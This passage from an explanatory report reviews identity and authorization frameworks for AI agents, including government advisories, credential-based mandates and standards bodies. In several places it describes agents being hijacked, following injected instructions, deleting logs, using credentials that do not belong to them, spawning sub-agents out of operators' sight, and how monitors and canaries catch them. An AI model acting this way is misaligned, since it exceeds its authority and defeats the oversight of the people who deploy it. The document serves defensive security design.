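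The NCCoE's project is supposed to close such gaps. It will test the tenets in demonstrations for companies and consumers, which goes further than the February plan. A consumer's agent usually comes from outside the business it deals with, so the project may have to address some questions that the concept paper put off. The planned practice guide will appear in NIST's SP 1800 series, with designs, build details and lessons learned. David Soto, security chief at Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts are "barely starting". He would rather agencies amend existing policies to explain how they apply to agents.

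### A warning from six agencies

Companies that want instructions before NIST finishes its guide can turn to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six cyber security agencies wrote it together, two from the United States, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

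The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is needed before handing it to an agent. If strictly applied, this advice would let the expense agent suggest free dates but probably not spend €900, whereas the Coalition for Secure AI would allow the purchase with its full set of controls.

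Many of the agencies' recommendations concern actions that this advice rules out, such as payments and changes to critical systems. The agencies explain that companies should start small, expand an agent's access as they learn how it behaves, and stay cautious until security practices and standards mature. The stricter controls therefore apply at a later stage, or to companies that have already gone further than the agencies recommend.

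They illustrate the risks with invented scenarios and name no real incident. In one, a company lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers:

1. The company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent.
2. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent and stop questioning its requests.
3. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges.
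4. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its job, so nobody notices for some time.

In another scenario, an agent that handles support tickets gets an "allow" decision when it starts and keeps relying on it after an attacker has taken over one of its components. In a third, an insider outside the IT department asks an agent that installs security patches to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to write to those files and nobody checks whether the insider does.

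The recommended controls address these cases fairly directly. To avoid relying on outdated decisions, a central service should recheck identity and permission at every request. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give more exact advice on identity than NIST has so far. They want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The agent should present fresh proof of identity before every privileged action. It should also show that it runs the expected, unmodified code. The company should keep a register of trusted agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse any agent or key not on it.

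The agencies overstate what mutual TLS can do. They want agents to use it for all calls "to ensure non-repudiation", so that nobody can later deny having made a request. But the messages that follow a mutual TLS check carry no signature that an auditor could verify later, so a log of the connection proves little if one side disputes it. The agencies also recommend signing authorized commands, which can provide the missing proof.

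### Delegation that operators cannot see

The six agencies treat delegation chains as an accountability problem. They warn that agents may start secondary tasks, create sub-agents or follow long delegation chains "in ways that are not always visible to operators". For example, the expense agent might create three helpers to compare hotels in Lisbon, and one of them might send Alice's dates to an outside price service. If the dates leak, her company, which thought it was running one agent, has to work out which of four sent them, possibly from logs that different systems keep in different formats.

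The agencies recommend a single log for all exchanges between agents. The register of trusted agents could also help expose hidden delegation, but only if each helper has its own key. The calendar would then refuse the helper until someone registers it, and the company would learn that it exists. A helper that borrows the expense agent's key would stay hidden. The agencies warn against sharing keys among agents, mainly because shared keys are easier to steal.

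They also want companies to stop agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A grant chain is a record of who passed authority to whom. The wording could mean that someone must approve every delegation, which must also expire and leave a record, or that an agent may delegate without approval as long as the delegation expires and leaves a record. The difference is large for an agent that creates helpers within seconds. Under the stricter reading, the expense agent would have to wait for permission before comparing hotels, unless the company had approved this kind of delegation in advance.

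A company needs a format for the record whichever reading it chooses, but the agencies do not name one. The `act` fields in the token-exchange standard are one candidate.

### Agents that break the rules on their own

The texts so far deal mainly with attackers, careless staff and badly designed permissions. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives advice for cases in which an agent oversteps its limits on its own. The six agencies had published their advisory more than five months earlier, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls *Key Practices* the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents.

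The ten practices are voluntary and cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, so they apply more to an AI company's laboratory than to Alice's employer. Companies that deploy such agents may also use them.

An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that breach the limits its operator has set. Uninstructed means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies therefore count actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. Applied to the expense agent, the definition sorts familiar cases as follows:

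| What happens | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| Planted text in an invitation makes the agent email a passport scan | No, because an attacker directed it |
| The agent finds Dana's old key in a file and uses it to read diaries that are closed to it | Yes, if the breach is significant |
| The agent tries the key, and the calendar refuses | Possibly a near-miss, which the agencies also want companies to track |
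| Bob asks an innocent question, and the agent gives him the chief executive's travel dates | Unclear, because Bob is neither the operator nor an attacker |

The first two cases may look much the same in the calendar's log, since both show a valid credential in use. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what the agent had read beforehand. That requires what NIST's concept paper calls tracking data flows, a control that few existing standards provide.

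NIST, NSA and CISA address identity mostly in the preparation stage. They want operators to give an agent only the access its task needs, and they count credential management among the basic practices that should already be in place. They tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also recommend measures that still work after an agent has found a credential. Operators should let agents communicate with one another only through intended channels, and should send any network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed addresses, so that an agent that finds a working password for an unlisted outside service cannot reach it.

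The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, for the detection stage, operators should define each agent's permitted actions and place "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has exceeded its limits. A canary could be a fake API key in a folder the agent has no reason to open. Any attempt to use the key would raise an alarm.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), Ariel Parnes, co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, objects that Practice 3.2, on monitoring, lists four layers to watch but leaves out identity. The four are the model, the harness (the software that runs the model and its tools), the host machine and the network. The omission matters when an agent uses a valid credential that does not belong to it. The network layer may show only an encrypted connection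 to a permitted address, but the service at the other end records which account logged in, from where and for what, and those details could show that something is wrong.

The objection applies only to the monitoring part of the guidance, given what the preparation stage includes. It is also stronger for the victim than for the laboratory, which can see in the harness that its agent has picked up a strange password. The company that owns the password cannot see the agent's model, harness or host, so its login records may be its only evidence.

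NIST's work partly supports Parnes. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarizes a November 2026 report on a NIST workshop in May with more than 400 participants. Participants thought that traditional monitoring, including identity monitoring, may miss prompt injection and unauthorized actions by agents, so adding a fifth layer to the list would not be enough. But they also wanted better control of the accounts and permissions that agents use. An agent can work through several connected services at once, so isolating one machine may not stop it. The report asks for more work on credential revocation and on containment based on what the agent is authorized to do.

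## How can a service judge an agent that comes from outside its own organisation?

When Alice's expense agent buys a ticket, the airline knows much less about the agent than her employer does. The airline did not issue the agent's identity, and it cannot inspect the agent's instructions or the machine it runs on. If the agent uses Alice's login, the airline may not know that an agent is involved.

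Websites often try to keep programs out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Biometric Update's *AI agents change the identity security question* mentions a video, shared by an OpenAI employee, in which GPT-6 Astra passes all 48 levels of a game based on these puzzles. A shop therefore can't rely on spotting agents that behave like customers. It needs agents to identify themselves and a way to check what they present.

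Inside one company, the identity provider checks an agent's identity, and NIST's February paper left outside agents for later. According to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, without an identity provider, services have no consistent way to verify what a user intended and no reliable way to validate an agent's identity, and users may have to hand their credentials to the agent.

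### What national ID systems can establish

Public offices face the same problem, although many governments can already check who a citizen is. On 11 November 2026, the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, held a webinar on agent identity. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that Marie Eichholtzer, a senior digital specialist at the World Bank, rated how well existing systems provide the information an office must have before it lets an agent act.

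| What the office needs to know | Rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the person approving the action? | Strong | Alice logs in with her national ID |
| On whose behalf does the agent act? | Partial | The agent may be working for Alice or for her father |
| May this person represent the company? | Weak | Alice says she is a director of a bakery |
| Does the agent's authority cover this action? | To be built | The agent may renew her licence, but may it change her address? |

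Biometric Update gives no scoring method, so these ratings are best read as one expert's judgement. A national ID system confirms who Alice is, but not whether she may act for a child, another adult or a company.

Some governments already run their own agents. Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, and Ukraine's Diia.AI lets citizens request income certificates in a chat. These governments know which agents they run, so they can judge them more easily than an agent that Alice gets from a private company.

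The World Bank separates three legal concepts that an office could easily confuse. Suppose Alice looks after her elderly father's affairs:

- **Representation** is the basis on which she may act for him, such as a power of attorney.
- **A mandate** is a defined grant of authority, such as permission to renew his disability card this year.
- **Delegation** is passing that authority on, for example to her agent, where the rules permit it.

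A valid power of attorney therefore does not show that Alice's agent may renew the card. The office also needs to know what authority she passed on to the agent and whether she was allowed to pass it on.

Services can check such grants in three ways. An office can keep its own record of who has authorized whom, but then Alice has to repeat the process at every office. It can also consult an authoritative source, such as Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations service, which lets online services check in real time whether someone may act for another person or an organization. Or the agent can present signed evidence, such as a verifiable credential.

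### A mandate for renewing a driving licence

Eichholtzer compared a verifiable credential to a sealed letter of authority, with a digital signature as the seal. Alice's phone signs with a private key that never leaves the phone, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The agent also needs a key pair, and the office can find the agent's public key through its decentralized identifier.

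GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) describes how a company could give an agent a mandate in this form. GLEIF, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, manages a worldwide system of identification codes for companies. Applied to Alice's driving licence, a similar procedure would work as follows:

1. The government issues a digital ID to Alice's wallet, an app on her phone that stores credentials. The ID links her name to her public key.
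2. The agent creates its own key pair and sends its identifier to the wallet.
3. The wallet asks Alice in plain words whether this agent may renew her licence. She approves with her fingerprint, and the wallet signs the mandate.
4. The agent sends the licensing office the renewal form, the mandate and the parts of Alice's digital ID that the office needs. The office replies with a random number, which the agent signs with its own private key.
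5. The office checks all three signatures. The government's signature confirms who Alice is, Alice's signature confirms that she authorized this agent, and the agent's signature confirms that it is the agent she named.
6. The office compares the request with the limits in the mandate and checks whether Alice has withdrawn it.
7. The office renews the licence, stores the mandate with the request, and notifies Alice.

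Eichholtzer listed what every grant of authority should record. Alice's mandate could look like this:

| Item | Alice's mandate |
|---|---|
| Principal, whose business it is | Alice |
| Grantor, who gives the authority | Alice |
| Actor, who will use it | The agent's identifier |
| Permitted acts and their limits | Renew one driving licence and pay a fee of up to €60 |
| Individual or joint action | Individual |
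| Validity and status | Valid until 31 December, not withdrawn |
| Further delegation | Not allowed |

For a disability card for Alice's father, he would be the principal and Alice the grantor, so the office would also need proof that she represents him. Joint action matters for companies whose rules require two directors to sign.

A thief who copies this mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. Planted text could still make the agent fill in the form wrongly, but the office would refuse a change of address, because the mandate doesn't cover one.

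This procedure requires the office to trust the government that issued the ID, and the office and the wallet must use the same definition of "renew". The office and the maker of the agent need not have dealt with each other before, whereas in OAuth the service relies on an authorization server it already trusts.

Checking whether a mandate has been withdrawn is harder than checking its signatures. Eichholtzer said that an office can check a credential offline. That is true of the signatures, but a mandate that Alice cancelled this morning still carries her valid signature. GLEIF therefore distinguishes the mandate's document, which does not change after issue, from its state, which includes whether the grantor has revoked it and how much of a spending limit the agent has used.

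For a single licence renewal, the office can ask for the current status. Payment providers that deal with fast agents may want to store the answer for a while, because each check takes time and costs money. If a provider refreshes its information every ten minutes and a hijacked agent makes one payment per second, up to 600 payments can go through after the owner has withdrawn the mandate. GLEIF does not specify who should set the acceptable delay or who should bear the loss.

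### Proposals for agents that buy and pay

The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), a group that develops open identity specifications, is working on a general version of such mandates. The specification is called the Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS), though it is not an operating system. Vouched, a company that sells identity verification, donated it in March 2026. It was originally designed for the Model Context Protocol and was renamed because it is meant to work with other agent protocols too.

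KYA-OS gives agents decentralized identifiers and records each delegation as a verifiable credential with an explicit scope. Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* describes three levels of conformance:

- **Level 1** uses identifiers that companies already have, such as those from ordinary login systems.
- **Level 2** adds full checks of decentralized identifiers, delegation through credentials, and support for revocation.
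- **Level 3** adds management of the agent from creation to retirement, audit records that nobody can change, and full support for KYA-OS on both sides.

A shop should therefore ask which level an agent meets, because an agent at level 1 may conform to KYA-OS and still carry no credential that shows what its user allowed. DIF says that KYA-OS works across organizations without prior coordination. A shop can check signatures that way, but it still has to decide whose signatures to believe. DIF's evidence so far is early demonstrations in which agents made purchases and the merchant could verify the agent, the buyer and the permission. DIF reports no measurements of fraud prevented or of cost.

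GLEIF's proposal focuses on the area that Eichholtzer rated weak, proof that someone may represent a company. Its existing Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code that identifies a company or other legal entity. GLEIF's *The verifiable LEI (vLEI)* describes a digital credential based on that code, which also lets others check the role and authority of people who act for the entity. The international standard ISO 17442-3 has defined this credential since 2024.

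GLEIF proposes to add an Agent Mandate Credential at the end of this chain. In its example, a finance chief holds a credential for her role and issues a mandate that lets a treasury agent exchange currencies up to a set limit for a set period. When the agent wants to make a transfer, it sends the payment provider the whole chain, from the company's identifier to the finance chief's role to the mandate. The provider checks the chain, the limits and any revocation, and then pays with credentials that it keeps to itself, so the agent never holds the company's bank login.

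If the finance chief leaves and the company withdraws her role credential, a provider that checks every link should refuse the agent's next payment. The company would then have to issue a new mandate to keep the agent running. Dana's API key, by contrast, kept working after she left.

GLEIF would establish who gave an agent its authority, for how long and within which limits, rather than wait for a universal agent identity, because an agent's model, tools and instructions keep changing. This is a sensible priority for a bank that wants to know who owes it money. But the mandate cannot show that the agent running today has the configuration the finance chief approved, a problem GLEIF lists for further work. GLEIF also concedes that the credentials can prove that authorization was given in advance but cannot settle how a court will interpret it.

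The Agent Mandate Credential is still a proposal, and GLEIF would benefit from its adoption because it runs the underlying identifier system. According to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*, the verifiable identifiers were tested in Project Aperta, a prototype for exchanging financial data across borders. That project focused on connecting financial services, not on agents. A second prototype, Agent-Anchor, bound organizational credentials to an automated agent, but GLEIF says it is not a deployed product.

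The FIDO Alliance, best known for passkeys, starts with user sign-in. A passkey replaces a password with a private key on the user's device. To use one, Alice typically has to unlock her phone, which she can't do while an agent works for her overnight. In April 2026, the Alliance set up a working group on authentication for agents, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The group wants users to be able to let an agent sign in without giving it their credentials, see what it does, and revoke its access. It also wants services to be able to tell a user's actions from those of her agent.

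A separate FIDO group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for payments. It starts from two existing designs, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and Google's Agent Payments Protocol. Under Google's protocol, Alice can confirm a particular purchase or approve rules in advance, such as "buy the Lisbon flight if it costs less than €600".

FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that work on the specifications had begun, and its web page lists them as still in development. Card networks have gone ahead without them, and according to GLEIF, Visa's and Mastercard's systems have been in regular use for payments by agents since December 2025.

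### The ITU's focus group

Several groups are designing credentials, so a licensing office in one country may be unable to read a mandate from another. To prevent this, the ITU launched the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA) in July 2026, with the backing of 54 governments. ITU (2026) says the group will develop frameworks for trusted digital identity and for keeping agents' behaviour accountable. Its co-chairs are Debora Comparin of Thales and Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant. Comparin wants to avoid repeating the history of digital identity for people, which still works poorly across borders after years of effort.

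The group passes its reports and specifications to the ITU's security study group or to other standards bodies, and does not write binding standards itself. One possible project is to analyse what properties a record of delegation should have, which could lead to a common form for mandates like Alice's. The ITU's terms of reference exclude agent protocols, AI governance and the content of national digital IDs. The group can therefore study how one country's office should read another country's credentials, but it cannot tell a government what to put in them.

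FG-TIDA held its first in-person meeting in Paris on 30 November and 1 December 2026. The ITU does not appear to have published any outcome by 5 December. The group plans to meet again in Geneva in January 2027 and in Dubai in May. The Next Web (2026) expects companies to set de facto standards in the meantime, and notes that the ITU cannot enforce its standards.

The World Bank advises governments not to wait. Most already have an ID system, a business registry and rules on representation. They could decide who issues and revokes authority, and then test one transaction, such as a licence renewal, from granting the mandate to withdrawing it.

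### Who keeps the register of trusted agents?

A mandate proves that Alice authorized an agent, but she may have authorized a bad one. Anyone can create a key pair, call a program "Licence Helper" and ask people to approve it. The World Bank therefore wants services to accept only verifiable agents and to keep a register of trusted ones.

If every office keeps its own register, an agent's maker has to apply to each one, which favours large companies. A single national register would be simpler, but its operator could shut a company out of every public service at once, so companies would need a way to appeal. A single world register is unlikely, since the ITU's terms of reference say that no single authority can establish or enforce trust across jurisdictions.

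Technical standards won't settle how a service should judge an outside agent. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* argues that they can define how an agent authenticates and what evidence it must leave, but that governments have to decide who must comply, who inspects, and what happens after a failure.

GLEIF considers three possible issuers for credentials about an agent's set-up: the cloud provider, the organization that uses the agent, or an outside service that vouches for it. It prefers the organization that uses the agent, because the chain of credentials then ends at an identifiable legal entity. This works better for Alice's employer than for Alice as a private citizen, who has no company identifier and probably can't assess the agent herself.

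A service that cannot reliably tell users apart may refuse everyone. In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days. A public office that cannot distinguish trusted agents from others might similarly block all agents.

Registration is also weak evidence of what an agent will do next. William Zhang of the World Bank compared running a group of agents to hosting a party for teenagers, where checking names at the door does not prevent trouble inside. Zhang wants systems to monitor what agents do, alone and as a group, and to be able to suspend them. A licensing office can do this only for actions on its own system, so it won't see what else the agent does with Alice's data.

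### What happens to privacy?

The three ways of checking a mandate expose different information. If each office asks a central service whether Alice may act for her father, its operator can learn which offices she deals with and when. A signed mandate on her phone avoids this, but the problem can return if the office has to contact a central server each time to check whether the mandate has been withdrawn.

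The mandate can also reveal too much. A credential that covers all of her father's affairs might disclose his disability to the licensing office. Separate mandates for separate tasks would help, as would selective disclosure, which lets the holder show only part of a credential. GLEIF also describes a way to prove that a limit is high enough without revealing it. If the fee is €45, the agent could prove that it may spend at least €45 without showing that Alice allowed €60.

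Even with these techniques, the office needs records, because if Alice disputes the renewal, it has to show what it checked and when. GLEIF says further work should define the smallest record that can settle a dispute without becoming a surveillance tool. In November 2026, the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data-protection authorities, adopted a resolution on AI agents. According to LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana*, the Assembly stressed that data-protection duties apply to AI agents and that human oversight matters.

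### Will people share their passwords anyway?

Sharing a password takes Alice a few seconds and works on almost every website. A mandate requires a wallet, an agent that supports mandates and an office that accepts them, so it is not the easy, secure option that NIST thinks consumers need before they stop sharing passwords.

Data from Hypr, which sells passwordless login, suggest that passwords are hard to give up even without agents. Biometric Update reports that Hypr found adoption of passwordless login had plateaued and that agents now leak more passwords than people do. GLEIF notes that some banks' terms prohibit customers from giving their credentials to third parties, so sharing them can also break a contract.

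A register could make the problem worse. The office can check only the agents that identify themselves, so an honest agent has to get onto the register and present a mandate, while one that uses Alice's password avoids both. Stricter rules for declared agents therefore increase the incentive to stay undeclared. FIDO's work could reduce this incentive if it makes signing in as an agent as easy as signing in with a password.

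In Europe, the wallets that could hold such mandates are not ready either. In November 2026, just over a month before the EU's digital identity wallets were due to launch, Biometric Update's *Building resilience into digital identity takes on new urgency* reported that their capabilities would vary from country to country and that none yet had official certification. Until Alice has a wallet that the licensing office accepts, she may have to give the agent her password if she wants it to renew her licence.

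## Where do the frameworks overlap, and where do they disagree?

Most of the main frameworks start by advising organizations to give each agent its own identity, replace permanent keys with short-lived credentials, and keep records of what the agent does. They differ more on what to do when an agent passes work to another agent, follows planted instructions or deals with another organization.

The table compares nine frameworks on nine points, and the marks follow these rules:

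- From "own identity" to "outside agents", *full* means that the framework has a risk entry, recommendation or requirement on the point. *Partial* means that it mentions the point, covers part of it or leaves it as an open problem. Otherwise the mark is *absent*.
- For named standards, *full* means that the framework names the standards a company would build with, and *partial* that it names a few in passing.
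- For evidence, *full* would take a test or measurement of the recommended controls. *Partial* means that the framework cites incidents, figures or practitioners' experience to show that the problem exists.

The marks for OWASP's list for agents, Kantara, NIST's tenets and the World Bank are based on published summaries, so any point missing from the summaries counts as absent.

| Framework | Own identity | Delegation chains | Short-lived credentials | Removal of old agents | Audit records | Prompt injection | Outside agents | Named standards | Evidence cited |
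|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, non-human identities | partial | absent | full | full | absent | absent | partial | partial | partial |
| OWASP, agents | full | partial | full | partial | partial | full | partial | partial | partial |
| Kantara | partial | partial | partial | full | partial | absent | full | absent | partial |
| Coalition for Secure AI | full | full | full | partial | full | partial | partial | full | absent |
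| OpenID Foundation | full | partial | full | full | full | partial | partial | full | partial |
| Cloud Security Alliance | full | partial | full | partial | partial | partial | full | full | partial |
| NIST tenets | full | partial | full | partial | full | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| ITU focus group | partial | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent | partial | absent | absent |
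| World Bank | full | full | partial | partial | partial | absent | full | partial | partial |

OWASP's older list gets a partial mark for "own identity" because it covers applications that share an identity, but not agents that run on a person's login. The Coalition for Secure AI names a real incident in a separate post, but not in its framework. The ITU's group has published plans but no specifications. No framework earns a full mark for evidence.

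### What nearly all of them share

Every framework in the table at least partly covers an agent's own identity, and six make a specific recommendation about it. Six also tell companies to use short-lived credentials.

Companies and coalitions not listed in the table ask for much the same. In March 2026, many of them answered a NIST request for information on agent security, separate from the concept paper. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation among those that wanted agents to have unique credentials, limited authorization and revocation at machine speed. According to the same digest, respondents agreed that NIST's general guidelines on digital identity are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. In *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments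 to NIST on Agentic AI*, Kotz describes comments from two industry coalitions, which want records that separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

Much of this advice is older than agents, and the frameworks mostly agree that it applies to them too. NIST points out that security professionals have warned against sharing passwords since passwords were introduced, and that lost long-lived tokens have caused serious incidents for years.

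The frameworks agree less on issues where agents differ from older software. Only the Coalition for Secure AI and the World Bank get a full mark on delegation chains. Only OWASP's list for agents gives prompt injection a main entry, and four frameworks don't address it.

### Is the agreement independent?

Much of it is not. NIST and the OpenID Foundation, for example, have been answering each other for over a year:

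1. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation published South's white paper on agent identity.
2. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues at NIST asked industry how to apply existing standards to agents. Their candidates included OpenID Connect, which the foundation maintains.
3. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) answered NIST's other request and pointed to its own white paper.
4. In August, NIST based its post on bad habits partly on the comments it had received, and recommended looking at AuthZEN, another of the foundation's specifications.
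5. In October, NIST published tenets that the comments had also shaped. According to Biometric Update, the project will pass what it learns back to the standards bodies.

This is a sensible way to write guidance, but the two organizations' agreement doesn't count as two separate findings. NIST's own texts also come from a small team. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, Bill Fisher, Harold Booth and Joshua Roberts wrote NIST's concept paper. Fisher and Galluzzo then wrote the August post, and they wrote the tenets with Booth.

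Some of the same companies are also involved in several of the frameworks. Palo Alto Networks helped rank OWASP's older list and sponsors the Coalition for Secure AI. Zscaler also sponsors the coalition, and one of its employees helped write the IETF draft for agents. Ping Identity had an author on that draft and paid for KuppingerCole's blueprint. Okta has authors on the draft, filed comments with NIST, and supplied a figure that the Cloud Security Alliance uses to show the scale of the problem. The largest dispute is over whether to extend existing systems or replace them. Microsoft sponsors the coalition, which wants to extend them, and is an "ambassador" for the Alliance's paper on replacing them.

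Academic-style papers don't provide a fully independent check either. Otsuka and colleagues criticize the frameworks but take much of their case against OAuth from the OpenID Foundation's white paper, the Cloud Security Alliance's paper and companies that sell related products. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* defends OAuth and cites the same white paper, the same IETF draft and OWASP. Both papers take their ratio of 144 non-human identities to each human one from Entro Security.

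The shared advice is more credible when people with less reason to agree also give it. The cyber security agencies behind the Australian-led advisory sell no identity products, and they also want each agent to have its own keys. Otsuka and colleagues think agents need new infrastructure, but they agree that authority should shrink each time it is delegated.

### Should agents use extended standards or new foundations?

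Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity software company WSO2, wrote the paper for an April 2026 workshop on digital identity. Kalyanasundaram argues that a receiving system still needs to know who is acting, on whose authority and within what limits, and that identity standards have dealt with those questions for twenty years. OAuth already has one procedure for programs acting on a person's behalf and another for programs acting in their own name. A company can also use token exchange to narrow authority at each hop, and can add an agent's model version, its trust level and the person liable for it to its SCIM record.

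Kalyanasundaram would allow a new mechanism only where existing standards cannot meet a requirement. Security specialists have studied those standards for years, and many products support them. NIST takes a similar position, and in September it finalized general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). Companies are also taking this approach. In *NIST and AI agents*, DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) say the agent system their employer, 1Password, is developing will work with existing ones. Otsuka and colleagues criticize the approach but report that the company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

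Otsuka and colleagues conclude that an identity system for agents needs new foundations and cannot be derived by relaxing or extending the one for people, because human identity rests on a body and legal standing that agents lack.

A commenter on NIST's August post, from a company called Hushmesh, makes the more practical argument that an agent is only as trustworthy as the servers, administrators and key stores of whoever runs it. When Alice's expense agent calls a booking agent at one firm, which calls a payment agent at another, the airline depends on the security of three companies. Ordinary tokens do not let the airline check those dependencies. Hushmesh wants cryptographic identifiers that link agents to the people, organizations and systems behind them.

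SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST, objects that under OAuth an agent that uses many services keeps stopping if a person has to approve each new connection. SpruceID would give the agent its own identity and let software grant it permissions, each for a purpose that a person can understand. Project Navi proposed an architecture for agents that write software, which splits the work between an untrusted agent, a hardened broker program and a privileged program that runs the commands.

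Each company recommends the kind of system it builds, but their positions overlap more than they seem to. SpruceID says its credentials should supplement existing logins, not replace them. Kalyanasundaram, who wants to extend OAuth inside a company, recommends verifiable credentials and decentralized identifiers between companies. Extending OAuth therefore seems the stronger choice for Alice's calendar, and they mainly disagree about the airline.

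SpruceID suggests settling the disagreement with a test at NIST's laboratory. The laboratory would give one agent tasks at several organizations, run it once with OAuth delegation and once with credentials that carry permissions, and compare the security, cost and scalability of the two approaches.

### Central registers or decentralized identifiers?

A central register gives a company one place to find an agent, its owner and its status, and to switch the agent off. It is weaker when agents work across companies. Kalyanasundaram explains that under ordinary federation, a service must set up trust in the other company's identity provider in advance. That provider must be online whenever someone logs in, and it sees who logged in, where, and what information it released. If Alice's agent uses forty hotel chains, her company needs forty such arrangements, and each chain depends on the company's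 login server.

With decentralized identifiers, a hotel can check the agent's credential itself, as the licensing office does with Alice's mandate. The issuer does not have to be online and does not learn where Alice is staying.

Astral (2026), in *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, also argues that an agent should be able to move between hosting companies. Astral is an AI agent, run by a human operator on the network behind the social platform Bluesky. It says that more than 40 autonomous agents have lasting identities there, and that an agent keeps its identifier, name and data when it switches hosts. The operator can also replace the agent's keys without changing its public identity. Astral therefore asked NIST to reconsider its decision to leave outside agents for later.

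Otsuka and colleagues reply that the decentralization is partly branding. Someone still has to run the registries that define types of identifier, decide which issuers to trust and publish lists of revoked credentials. Small organizations that can't take part in this work may be shut out, as they might be with a central register. Kalyanasundaram concedes that companies have not settled who should maintain the lists of trusted issuers, or how to revoke a hijacked agent's credential quickly when nobody contacts the issuer.

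Both designs need a trusted list. A central register lists agents, while a decentralized system can list just the issuers, which is much less work when a company's agents come and go within minutes. GoDaddy's proposal to NIST for an Agent Name Service falls between the two because it ties agents to web domains. Each company controls the names under its own domain, but the domain system above it has central operators.

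A register is the obvious choice for Alice's employer, as even the Cloud Security Alliance accepts. A list of issuers looks more manageable for an airline that deals with agents from thousands of employers, provided the airline can get revocation notices in time.

### A lasting identity or one per task?

When NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or temporary, SpruceID answered that companies need both. The agent keeps one identity, tied to its owner and its hardware and software, while its permissions last only for a task or session. Investigators can then follow the same agent over months, and someone who steals its credentials gets only the permissions for the current task or session. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a similar split.

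A lasting identity also lets security staff learn an agent's usual behaviour. Kalyanasundaram wants companies to do this for each agent and flag any departures. If the expense agent had a new identity for every trip, staff could not tell that it had started reading diaries at 3 a.m.

The best argument for separate identities is that a lasting one attracts thieves, as South warned, and reduces its user's privacy. If Alice's agent shows the same identifier to a hotel, a clinic and a bank, the three can combine what they know about her. Otsuka and colleagues point out that cryptography can hide a credential's contents, but the log still records when an agent asked for a check and from whom. Investigators need to link events that privacy requires keeping unlinked, and Otsuka and colleagues know of no framework that achieves both. A company could use one identifier inside its own systems and a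 different one for each outside service, and keep the key that links them.

Temporary permissions don't settle when an updated agent becomes a different agent. The Box Commons, a trade association in formation, proposes a strict rule in its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It would tie an agent's identity to its model version, instructions, tools and safety controls. A change to any of them should trigger re-identification, and possibly a new safety check. If a colleague of Dana's adjusted the expense agent's instructions every week, the company would have to re-identify the agent each time.

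Astral goes further and argues that identity depends on what an agent is allowed to do. In its view, an agent that can only read posts is a different entity from one that can also write them and use tools, even if both run on the same model under the same identifier.

These rules would catch identity drift, where an agent's abilities change under an old approval, but they lose the history that makes a lasting identity useful. A simpler arrangement is to keep the identifier, record every version under it, and require a new approval when the agent gets a more capable model or a new tool. Someone could then correct a spelling mistake in the instructions without a new approval.

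### Does human approval protect anyone?

All the frameworks keep human approval for some agent actions, but none requires it for every action. They disagree about how much protection that approval provides.

A person can stop an irreversible action and can notice that a request makes no sense even when every permission is valid. Approval also assigns responsibility. Kalyanasundaram would pause a high-risk action until someone approves it.

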